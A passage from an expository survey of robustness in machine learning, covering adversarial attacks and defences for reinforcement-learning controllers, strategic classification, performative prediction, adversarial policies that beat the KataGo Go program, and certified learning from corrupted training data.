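| BARPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

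BARPO did best under attack on all four tasks and lost little or no performance without attack, though on Hopper its lead over the smoothness penalty was only 4%. An attack that is too weak for testing can therefore still be useful for training. The comparison includes no policies with memory, so it doesn't show whether BARPO beats the best combination from 2021.

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also weaken the attacker during training, but by an amount that depends on the state. In their example, an agent has to cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker can completely scramble its observations there, no policy can cross, and the agent learns nothing. The same attack would do little harm in open ground. They therefore limit the attack so that the agent can still achieve the worst-case return plus a share $\alpha$ of the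 gap between the worst-case and normal returns. If the agent could earn 100 without attack and 20 under the strongest one, then with $\alpha=0.3$ the attack must leave at least 44 achievable. They report that policies trained with intermediate values of $\alpha$ withstood a wide range of attack strengths and kept their performance without attack.

### Safety limits and attacks linked across time

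Some policies must keep a cost, such as the number of collisions, below a limit while they earn rewards. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study attacks on such policies in which each false reading depends on the one before. If $p_t$ is the change to the reading at time $t$, the attacker must keep to

$$\|p_t-p_{t-1}\|\le\epsilon_t,\qquad \epsilon_t=\epsilon_{t-1}+\alpha\|p_{t-1}\|.$$

The permitted step grows as the attack continues. With $\alpha=0.5$ and both the first change and the first permitted step at 0.1 m, the vehicle's first four readings could be wrong by 0.1, 0.25, 0.53 and 1.06 m, and the error in the fifth could reach the 2 m limit. A filter that rejects sudden jumps might let the first few changes through.

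This attacker has less freedom than one who can choose any change of up to 2 m at every step, so a policy that withstands every sequence of such changes also withstands the linked ones. But defences trained on single-step attacks lack this guarantee, and Xu and colleagues argue that they fail under linked attacks.

Their defence estimates the highest total cost that the attacker could cause and keeps that estimate below the limit. The estimate is computed like the worst-case value above, but with a maximum over costs instead of a minimum over rewards. The paper's training formula has a minimum here, presumably a misprint, since that would estimate the lowest cost. The defence also makes rewards less predictable from one step to the next, so that an attacker has more trouble learning what lowers them. Across four tasks, it cut the safety cost under linked attacks by a factor of up to 190.77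 and raised the reward by a factor of up to 1.34. A ratio as large as 190 can arise simply because one of the costs is close to zero.

### Attacking a learned model of the world

Memory can also help the attacker. Suppose the vehicle smooths its readings by adding 90% of its previous distance estimate, adjusted for its own movement, to 10% of the new reading. One reading that is 2 m too high raises the estimate by only 0.2 m. Ten such readings in a row raise it by 1.3 m, and after ten correct readings it is still 0.45 m too high.

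Agents with a learned world model rely heavily on memory. They compress camera images into an internal state, predict how that state will change, and train their policy partly on imagined sequences of events. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, tested four such agents, all variants of a design called Dreamer, on 20 simulated tasks in robotic manipulation and movement. The attacker knew everything about the agent and could change each pixel slightly. He used one of five objectives:

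- change the distribution of actions;
- change how random the actions are;
- lower the agent's estimate of its own prospects;
- push the internal state away from its correct value;
- make the predicted and observed internal states disagree.

Attacks on the value estimate, the internal state or the predictions could do as much damage as attacks on the actions, so a test that looks only at actions can miss serious weaknesses. The attacks targeted every frame, half of the sequence or only occasional frames. Early and frequent attacks did the most harm, as one would expect if errors persist in memory. Compressing, smoothing or adding noise to the images helped little once the attacker accounted for these defenses.

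The benchmark computes each change from gradients for the current frame and does not train an attacker to plan over the whole episode. Its results may therefore understate the danger, for the same reason that single-step attacks on the vehicle do. Zhang, Tan and colleagues cite a related project, WMAttack, in which an automated search found stronger attacks on such agents than people had chosen by hand.

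### Changed actions

An attacker, a worn part or a gust of wind can also change a controller's actions rather than its observations. A vehicle that stops in 19 m when braking at 8 m/s² needs 21.7 m if its brakes deliver only 7 m/s². In 2019 Chen Tessler and colleagues studied agents facing an attacker that sometimes replaces their action with its own, or mixes the two. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, let the attacker add a change $\delta$ of limited size to every action.

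The agent still sees its true state, so this is a form of uncertain dynamics, and a worst-case Bellman equation applies again. For a policy that picks the action $\pi(s)$, it is

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}Q\big(s',\pi(s')+\delta\big)\Big].$$

Nie and colleagues prove that repeatedly evaluating a policy with this equation and improving it leads to the best policy under attack, without training an attacker. The proof requires exact values, which neural networks only approximate. In practice, they train an ordinary value estimate alongside the worst-case one. When the two estimates would change the policy in opposite directions, Nie and colleagues remove from each change the part that works against the other. They report better results against several kinds of action attack, with little loss of performance when there is no attack.

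### Guarantees on the return

A certificate for a controller has to cover a whole episode. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) reviews the main methods. Björn Lütjens and colleagues published one in 2020 that computes a lower bound on the value of each action over all states that could have produced the reading, then takes the action with the highest bound. If the reading is 21 m, the true distance could be 19 m, where driving on leads to a crash, so the vehicle brakes. This guarantee covers one decision at a time, and Xu and colleagues object that an action that is safe now can still lead to states where the next false reading does more harm.

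Randomised smoothing can cover the whole episode. The developer adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every reading and measures how often the noisy policy succeeds. The proof for classifiers does not carry over directly, because the attacker can choose later changes after seeing the effect of earlier ones. In 2021 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that this extra freedom does not weaken the bound. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability $p$ without attack, the classifier formula $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-r/\sigma)$ therefore also gives a lower limit on its chance of success under attack. Here $r=\sqrt{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2}$ combines the changes to all the readings, and $\delta_t$ is the change at time $t$. An attacker who can change each of $T$ readings by $b$ has $r=b\sqrt T$, so the guarantee weakens as the episode gets longer. With $p=0.99$ and $b=0.2\sigma$, it falls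 as follows:

| Readings in the episode | Total change $r$ | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.2\sigma$ | 98.3% |
| 25 | $\sigma$ | 90.8% |
| 100 | $2\sigma$ | 62.8% |
| 400 | $4\sigma$ | 4.7% |

To keep the same guarantee over four times as many readings, the developer must either halve the change that the certificate allows per reading or double the noise that the policy has to work with.

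Other guarantees also become less useful over long horizons. The bound used to justify the smoothness penalty limits the loss of value to the largest change an attacker can cause in the policy's actions, times a constant that contains $\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2$. This factor rises from 90 at a discount factor of 0.9 to 9,900 at 0.99, while the maximum possible return grows only tenfold. The denominator is squared because a longer horizon gives the attacker more opportunities to provoke a wrong action and makes each wrong action matter for longer. A 2022 method by Fan Wu and colleagues instead lists the sequences of actions that the attacker could provoke. This can give tighter bounds, but an attacker who can force a choice between two actions at each of 20 steps already creates about a million sequences.

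Li, Panda and Xiang certify a measure that also penalises variation in the return, the same exponential utility as in Hansen and Sargent's multiplier criterion. They replace the set of possible attacks with a larger set, containing all distributions within a given divergence of the unattacked one, because its worst case is easier to compute. With normal noise, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the readings with and without attack is $r^2/2\sigma^2$, so if the change per reading is fixed, the set's radius grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

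In experiments on standard simulated tasks and a machine-replacement problem, policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher guaranteed returns than policies trained for average return, especially against large attacks. Past a certain level of risk aversion, the guarantees fell because the policies had become too conservative to earn much even without an attack.

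## Opponents and applicants who adapt to a deployed rule

A rule can fail even if nobody falsifies its inputs. A loan applicant who learns which factors raise a credit score can change them, and a player who studies a game program's moves can exploit their patterns. A rule's results on past data are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform against people who respond to it.

A best response to a rule is the strategy that earns the most against it. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the exploitability of a rule $\pi$ is

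$$\max_\sigma u(\sigma,\pi)-v,$$

where $u(\sigma,\pi)$ is the average payoff of an opponent with strategy $\sigma$, and $v$ is what the opponent would earn if both sides played perfectly.

Suppose a program plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, so $v$ is 0. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, which earns 0.25 a round. No other strategy earns more, so the program's exploitability is 0.25. An opponent who always plays rock breaks even, and one who plays scissors half the time and rock and paper a quarter of the time each loses about 0.06 a round. A test against any particular opponent gives only a lower limit on exploitability, so the program could win for months against people who favor scissors and still be exploitable.

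### Applicants who raise their scores

Suppose a lender approves everyone with a credit score of at least 60, because people with such scores repay. Approval is worth 10 to an applicant. Applicants can raise their scores, for example by opening credit lines, but each extra point costs them 1 and doesn't change whether they repay. There is one applicant at every whole score from 40 to 100. Everyone who starts at 50 or above can get a loan, assuming the person at 50, who just breaks even, also makes the effort. The lender can respond by raising the cutoff.

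| Bar | Unqualified people approved | Qualified people rejected | Average cost for a qualified person to reach the bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 65 | 5 | 0 | 0.37 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | 1.34 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 | 2.93 |

A cutoff of 70 restores the selection the lender wanted, but an applicant with a true score of 60 now spends 10 to get a loan worth 10.

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds. The lender publishes a rule $f$, where $f(y)$ is the value of the decision on an application with features $y$. An applicant with true features $x$ then submits

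$$\Delta(x)=\arg\max_y\,\{f(y)-c(x,y)\},$$

where $c(x,y)$ is the cost of changing $x$ to $y$. The lender wants the decisions on the altered applications to be right for the original ones. Unlike the thief in the fraud example, many applicants want the same outcome as the lender, since both gain when a reliable borrower gets a loan.

The lender's problem is easy if the cost is separable, meaning that $c(x,y)=\max\{0,\,c_2(y)-c_1(x)\}$. If approval is worth $V$, an applicant ends up with a loan when the cheapest approved application costs less than $V$:

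$$\min_{y\text{ approved}}c_2(y)-c_1(x)<V.$$

The applicant's features enter this condition only through $c_1(x)$, so every rule has the same effect as a threshold on $c_1$, and the lender only has to choose one number. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020), which works with a wider class of costs, argues that separable costs are unrealistic because they imply that, of any two applicants, at least one can change into the other for free. But a person with a high income and no savings and a person with a low income and large savings would both have to pay to look like the other.

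Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using an estimate of how much revenue each change would cost a spammer. The method beat a standard classifier even when the estimate was well off and spammers changed little. The experiment used real reviews, but the researchers simulated the spammers' responses.

A lender that wants to keep its rule secret may not be able to. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from past decisions. Regulators may also require the lender to publish its criteria.

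### Who pays for the higher bar

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the last column of the table the social burden. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, any rule that is more accurate than the ordinary bar once people respond to it also has a higher social burden. Raising the bar above the most accurate level isn't worth considering, because it lowers accuracy and increases the burden. A lender that gives some weight to its customers' costs might therefore choose a bar between 60 and 70.

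The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose each point is twice as hard to gain for some applicants because they have less time or money. Gaining more than five points is then not worthwhile for them, so a bar of 70 rejects those with true scores from 60 to 64, although they would repay. Milli and colleagues show that raising accuracy can widen the gap in burden between advantaged and disadvantaged groups, and illustrate this with data on American credit scores.

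These results assume that everyone plays a best response. Milli and colleagues concede that people probably don't, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) questions the same assumption. If only half the applicants in the example raise their scores, a bar of 60 approves five unqualified people and a bar of 70 rejects five qualified ones. If fewer than half do, raising the bar causes more mistakes. The lender should measure how many people respond before it raises the bar. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017) studies a lender that doesn't know people's costs and has to learn from their responses to a series of rules.

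The example also assumes that what applicants do to raise their scores never makes them more likely to repay. If they gained points by paying off other debts, those who reached 60 might become good borrowers, and the lender would have less reason to raise the cutoff.

### Retraining on data that the rule has changed

A lender often retrains on recent records instead of working out how applicants will respond. With a bar of 60, eleven people have a recorded score of exactly 60, and only one of them is qualified. Retraining raises the bar to 61, where two of the eleven people at the bar are qualified. The bar keeps rising until it reaches 65, where six of the eleven are qualified. The lender stops there because rejecting that group would cause more mistakes than approving it, but it still approves five unqualified people, while a bar of 70 would approve no unqualified people.

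Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse all cases in which a deployed model changes the data. Let $\mathcal D(\theta)$ be the distribution of data after the deployment of a model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell(Z;\theta)$ the model's loss on a record $Z$. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data that it produces itself, while an optimal model has the lowest loss when each alternative also faces the data that it would produce:

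$$\theta_S=\arg\min_\theta\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta_S)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),\qquad \theta_O=\arg\min_\theta\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mathcal D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

The bar of 65 is stable, but only 70 is optimal. The shop had the same problem. It settled on a price of 10 euros, a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because its model fitted the sales at that price.

Retraining may also never settle on a stable prediction. Perdomo and colleagues describe a bank that charges more interest to people with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose the true default rate is 6% plus half the predicted rate. If the bank first predicts 6%, it observes 9%, retrains, observes 10.5%, and gradually approaches 12%, the only rate at which the prediction matches the outcome. But if each predicted percentage point added 1.2 points to the true rate, the predictions would rise from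 6% to 13.2% to 21.8%, and keep rising until nearly everybody defaulted.

The general condition depends on three constants. Changing the parameters by a distance of 1 moves the data by a Wasserstein distance of at most $\varepsilon$. The slope of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of change in the parameters or the data, and the loss has a curvature of at least $\gamma$. Perdomo and colleagues prove that

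$$\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_S\|\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta_t-\theta_S\|,$$

so retraining converges if $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$. The curvature keeps the new parameters close to their old values, and the other two constants limit how hard the changed data can pull them away. For squared error $\beta=\gamma=2$, and retraining converges if $\varepsilon$ is below 1. The bank's error halves in each round because $\varepsilon$ is 0.5.

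Suppose applicants choose new features $x'$ to minimize their predicted risk $\theta^\top x'$ plus a penalty $\|x'-x\|^2/2\varepsilon$ for changing their original features $x$. Their best response is $x'=x-\varepsilon\theta$. A larger $\varepsilon$ means that people can change their features more easily, and retraining is least reliable when changes are easy.

A stable model can be far from optimal even when retraining converges. The bank minimizes its average squared error by predicting 0%. This prediction is wrong, but it lowers the true default rate to 6%, which gives an error of 0.06, compared with 0.106 at the stable prediction of 12%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models are at most $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart, where $L$ limits how fast the loss changes with the data. For the bank, this limit is 100 percentage points, which rules nothing out because all predictions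 lie between 0% and 100%.

Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) show in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for more problems when it uses data from earlier deployments as well as the latest one. Suppose drivers avoid a road when an app predicts a delay, so that the true delay is 44 minutes minus 1.2 times the prediction. A prediction of 20 minutes would come true. If the first prediction is 25, retraining on only the latest data gives 14, 27.2 and then 11.4, and the swings keep growing. If the app pools the data from its last two deployments, the swings shrink by about 23% a round. Pooling two rounds would not make retraining converge for the bank with the factor of 1.2, because its errors are all in the same direction.

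These proofs require the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters, which is rarely true for neural networks. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) models the data as depending on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. The user still has to know how sensitive the data are to the model, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any one assumption fails.

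### Beating a superhuman Go program

A loan applicant wants one favourable decision, while an opponent in a game wants the rule to fail and may be able to practise against it thousands of times. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) looked for a best response to KataGo, the strongest public program for the board game Go. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and capture a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it.

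KataGo learned Go by playing against itself (self-play). Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search looks ahead from the current position. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) puts the threshold for superhuman play at 64 visits.

The attackers could run a fixed copy of KataGo on any position but couldn't see the network's weights, and they had to win with legal moves. They trained an adversary program in games against the fixed copy. The adversary learned only from its own moves, and when it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It played early, weak versions of KataGo first and moved on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

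The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer rules. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. A hand-written restriction on passing stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the protected version, and it found a different weakness. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

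This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. More search helped KataGo, but the attack still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware. If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as −1, and each side plays black half the time, perfect play by both sides averages 0. A 97% win rate would then put KataGo's exploitability at 0.94 or more, out of a maximum of 1.

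KataGo beats the best professionals, and the adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs. This shows that the adversary wins by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo rather than by playing Go well.

People can exploit the weakness too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. He also won when the bot started with nine extra stones, and a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. The adversary, which had not trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, still won 6.1% of its games against the first and 3.5% against the second.

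### Three defences

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. The original adversary soon lost nearly every game. Wang and colleagues then trained that adversary further against the new version, raising its win rate to 47% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested this defence after more training, along with two others. They trained new adversaries against each finished defence, as an adaptive test requires.

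**Training on attack positions.** By May 2024, KataGo had trained on attack positions for well over a year, and they made up a few tenths of a percent of its games. The developer had also added positions from two of the newer attacks.

**Iterated adversarial training.** The researchers started from the 2022 network and ran nine rounds of alternating training, as in the robot experiments. Each round produced a new defender and a new adversary. The defender played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its skill at ordinary Go.

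KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Someone had suggested that such a network learns a local test for whether a group is safe and that this test fails on large rings. The researchers therefore trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The table shows how the new adversaries performed. Compute is the adversary's training compute as a share of the defender's. Both totals include compute inherited from earlier versions.

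| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits | Compute | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 13% | 65% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, last adversary of the series | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
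| Nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 512 | under 5% | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 4,096 | under 5% | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one in the table that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, expecting to take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture, and a group that KataGo had counted as dead survives.

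Most of the transformer's 467% is compute used to train the original adversary. The extra training against the transformer took about 409 days on one graphics processor, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself. Without that extra training, the original adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits, which suggests that the transformer shares a weakness with the network the adversary was first trained to beat.

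The defences stopped the attacks they had trained on. Each defender learned to beat the previous adversary in over 95% of games at 256 visits, and the last defender beat all the earlier adversaries. The last defender was also harder to attack when it searched more. A newly trained adversary stalled at a 4% win rate when the defender used 4,096 visits, whereas the original cyclic adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended network at high visits. The defender showed no such gain at 256 visits, where the new adversary was winning over 60% of games after 500 processor-days, sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network.

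Iterated training also made the defender a weaker player. At 4,096 visits for both sides, the undefended network from 2022 won 66% of its games against the last defender. Training the attackers used 18 times as much compute as training the defenders, which limited the defender's training to nine rounds of attacks.

It is useful to express an adversary's training compute as a share of its target's, because training an equal program by the same method would take 100% and that program would win half its games against the target. An adversary that wins 81% with under 5% has therefore found a way to win that takes much less compute than learning to play well. Tseng and colleagues also compare the defended programs with human players. An amateur could answer each cyclic attack in their main examples by capturing the small group inside the ring first, but none of the defended programs reliably did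 so.

### What self-play leaves out

The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolution causes the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which all these programs used. A program that plays only itself trains on the positions it tends to create, and neither side is likely to steer towards rings unless it has learned that they are dangerous.

KataGo's developer writes, in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the experiments, that rings can differ in size, the number of empty points they touch, the state of the group inside and many other ways, so the number of combinations is enormous. Ordinary fights between groups vary as much, but self-play produces plenty of them. Rings are rare, and what the network learns from other fights doesn't carry over to them well enough. An adversary needs to find only one combination that the network misjudges and has no reason to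 look for others, so training on that combination leaves the network vulnerable to the rest.

He thinks the gift attack has a separate cause. The rule against repetition almost never changes which move is right, and the network's estimates for these positions stay the same when he switches the rule. The gap is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it more easily.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has yet confirmed it by training an equally strong Go program without self-play and attacking it the same way. Such a test could use methods that train a population of different players, or methods that aim directly at an unexploitable strategy, as programs for poker and the board game Stratego have done. Faster ways to find attacks would also help. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches, without training an adversary, for game situations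 that expose a policy's mistakes.

KataGo's developers released its first official version with transformer models on 29 July 2026. They described the models as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones and planned to use them for self-play. Greater strength is not evidence that the cyclic weakness is gone, since the earlier transformer had it too. Testing for it would require a newly trained adversary.

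### Beyond Go

Tseng and colleagues chose Go because they expected robustness to be easier to achieve there than elsewhere. The programs are far better than any human, the attacker can only make legal moves, and the game is adversarial, so a program that plays well should also resist attack. They argue that if simple defences fail in Go, success in more open settings will probably be harder. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may instead be unusually vulnerable.

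*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) used AlphaZero's method, on which KataGo's is based, to train programs to play Connect Four and Chomp, where a solver can determine who should win. When the Connect Four program played itself, the player in a lost position went on to win in 117 of 814 cases, so the other player must have made a mistake. These errors show that strong play can be far from perfect, but not that an adversary could reliably force them.

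Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained adversaries that share the victims' environment but don't take part in their task. The adversaries were rewarded for damaging or delaying the victims. They cut the victims' win rate by 87% to 96% on four maps of the strategy game StarCraft II, and by 80% and 40% in two driving simulations. The victims were well-trained policies in simulators, and the attackers could place their agents freely, which would be harder on a real road.

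A long winning record is weak evidence against such weaknesses. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, and people who lose to a program have some reason to look for its weaknesses, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the cyclic weakness before their adversary found it. The same caution applies to the agent for an online strategy game that Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) report in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. It came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

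The result applies less well to systems that can change during an attack. KataGo's attackers could play any number of games against a copy that never learned from them, whereas a lender can limit how often a person applies, watch for many similar applications and change its rule. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences of this kind, which update the program while the adversary is still searching. Limits on practice are less useful if the attacker can obtain a similar system. The cyclic strategy was found by attacking an open program, and people have since used it to beat closed ones, including Tencent's FineArt.

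## Learning from corrupted data

The adversaries in Go could only play against finished programs, but someone who can write to the training data can change the decision rule a system learns. If a clerk enters false sales, the shop fits its model to them, and the false records influence every later order. The shop usually can't tell which records are false, so it needs a method that limits how much a small share of false records can change the fitted model.

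### Random and chosen corruption

Huber's model of contamination mixes the true distribution $P$ with an arbitrary one, $Q$:

$$(1-\epsilon)P+\epsilon Q.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of false records, and each record has the same chance of being false, whatever its true value. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas, 2025) uses a stronger contamination model, in which an adversary looks at all the genuine records and then replaces a share $\epsilon$ of them with any values.

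Suppose the shop near the stadium has a hundred records, ten of them from match days. Under Huber's model with $\epsilon=10\%$, about nine genuine match days would typically remain. A clerk who can choose which records to replace swaps all ten match days for ordinary ones. The records then look the same as those of a shop with no stadium nearby, so no method can recover the difference. Average demand in the records is 80 units, but the true average is 90.

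This limit applies generally. A distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$ can have a share $\epsilon$ of its probability about $\sigma/\sqrt\epsilon$ away from the rest. Removing that share moves the mean by about $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$, which for the shop is $30\times\sqrt{0.1}$, or 9.5 units. Unless the analyst knows more about the distribution, no estimate of the mean can guarantee a much smaller error.

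### Medians and trimming

If a data set contains 99 values of 10 and one of 1,000, the mean is 19.9 and the median is 10. Changing the 1,000 to a million raises the mean to about 10,010 but leaves the median at 10. An adversary has to control about half the records to move the median outside the range of the genuine values.

A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the records at each end and averages the rest. Dropping 1% at each end of this data set leaves 98 values of 10. The trimmed mean uses more of the data than the median does, but it is safe only if neither end has more false records than the number dropped there.

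Both methods also ignore genuine extremes. If the shop trims 10% from each end of its true records, it discards every match day and estimates average demand at 80. Its ordering rule is less of a problem because it uses the 80th percentile, which is already fairly robust. The clerk would have to record 11 of the 90 ordinary days as match days before the order jumped from 80 to 180.

### Why trimming each measurement is not enough

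Suppose each record contains 10,000 measurements. In genuine records these are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One record in a hundred is false, with every measurement equal to 1. Because 1 is an ordinary value, trimming each measurement separately does not single out the false records. They raise the mean of each measurement by only 0.01, but the combined shift has a Euclidean length of $0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=1$. Using the median of each measurement instead of the mean gives a shift of about 1.3. With four times as many measurements, both shifts would double.

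Dropping the records furthest from the centre does not work either, because genuine and false records are both typically about $\sqrt{10{,}000}=100$ from the centre.

The false records do have one unusual property, which is that they all lie in the same direction. The variance of the data along that direction is about 100, compared with 1 along any direction at right angles to it. Li and colleagues use a filter that looks for such directions:

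1. Compute the weighted mean of the records and the direction in which they vary most.
2. Find the records furthest from the mean along that direction, up to a share $\epsilon$ of the total weight.
3. Reduce their weights in proportion to the square of that distance, so that the furthest record loses all its weight.
4. Repeat until the filter has removed a share of about $2\epsilon$.

In the example, the first round removes every false record. In general, the remaining error is at most a constant times $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$, where $\sigma$ is the largest standard deviation of the genuine data in any direction. This limit does not grow with the number of measurements $d$, but the number of records the filter needs is roughly proportional to $d\log d/\epsilon$.

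### Two kinds of robustness that conflict

Distributionally robust methods protect against a shift by giving more weight to records with a high loss, since such cases may become more common, whereas robust statistics gives these records less weight because they may be false.

An analyst has the earlier data, 99 values of 10 and a single 1,000, and wants one number that is close to future values. Minimising the average squared error gives 19.9. Minimising the conditional value at risk, which here is the average squared error over the worst 10% of records, gives 109, because the worst ten always include the 1,000. If the 1,000 is a typing error and the true value is 10, guarding against a shift increases the analyst's error tenfold, from 9.9 to 99. If it is a genuine wholesale order and such orders may become more frequent, the median of 10 is the dangerous choice because it ignores them.

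The two approaches are closely related mathematically. Kuhn and colleagues point out that many estimators from robust statistics come from optimising for the best distribution in an ambiguity set instead of the worst. For example, if a helper may delete one record to minimise the analyst's loss, he deletes the 1,000, and the answer is 10.

Li and colleagues resolve the conflict by noting that contamination happens before training and distribution shift happens afterwards. The ambiguity set should therefore surround the clean distribution rather than the recorded one, so the analyst has to estimate the clean distribution first.

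### Combining the two

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, instead handle both problems with one ambiguity set, which contains every distribution reachable from the records by changing a share $\epsilon$ of them arbitrarily and moving the rest a short distance. Li and colleagues object that the worst-case distribution in this set may still include the false records. If the permitted distance shrinks to zero and the analyst knows nothing about the spread of the clean data, a practical version of the method minimises the average loss over the worst $1-\epsilon$ of the records. With $\epsilon=1\%$, it drops one of the tens and keeps the 1,000, so the answer is 20, slightly worse than the ordinary mean. Li and colleagues consider the method better suited to outliers in the data a model is applied to after training.

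In 2021 Runtian Zhai and colleagues proposed dropping the records with the highest losses and applying distributionally robust training to the rest. This gives 10 in the simple example but can fail when records have many measurements. Suppose training starts from the contaminated mean in the example with 10,000 measurements. The squared distance from that mean is 9,801 for a false record and about 10,001 for a typical genuine one. Dropping the 1% of records with the highest losses therefore removes only genuine ones, mostly on the side away from the false records. The next estimate moves towards the false records, and the process repeats. Li and colleagues give a similar counterexample.

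Their own method applies to linear models with a convex loss whose slope is limited, such as the absolute error or the logistic loss, but not the squared error. For these models, a penalty on the size of the coefficients again protects against a Wasserstein shift in the inputs. Fitting the model requires repeatedly averaging the input vectors, each multiplied by a bounded number. The method computes these averages with the filter, so false records have little influence on them.

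Let $L(w)$ be the worst expected loss of coefficients $w$ over all distributions within the chosen distance of the clean one. With high probability, the fitted coefficients $\hat w$ satisfy

$$L(\hat w)\le L(w^*)+C\,\sigma\zeta\sqrt\epsilon\,\|w^*\|,$$

where $w^*$ are the best coefficients, $\zeta$ is the steepest slope of the loss and $C$ is a constant. If the share of false records rises from 1% to 4%, the allowance for error doubles. With no false records the problem is ordinary distributionally robust optimisation, and with no shift it is ordinary robust statistics. The paper offers proofs rather than experiments, so it doesn't show how large $C$ is in practice or how the method compares with simpler ones on real data.

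*Robust learning with local and global adversarial corruptions* describes another two-stage method, which cleans the data and then applies distributionally robust optimisation. It covers an adversary who replaces some training records and slightly changes the others.

### A certificate by partition and vote

These guarantees concern average loss. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) certifies individual predictions against changes to the training data, as randomised smoothing does against changes to the input. It splits the training data into $k$ separate parts, trains a model on each and lets the models vote. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part from its content alone, so adding or removing a record affects one part and at most one vote.

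If 101 models vote 70 to 31, an adversary who adds or removes 19 records can change at most 19 votes, so the result is at worst 51 to 50 and the answer stays the same. In general, the certificate is half the lead, rounded down, with a small correction for ties. Altering a record counts as two changes because the altered record may move to a different part, so the same vote can withstand 19 added or removed records but only 9 altered ones. If records were assigned to parts using something the adversary could not change, such as a reliable record number, the vote could withstand 19 altered records too.

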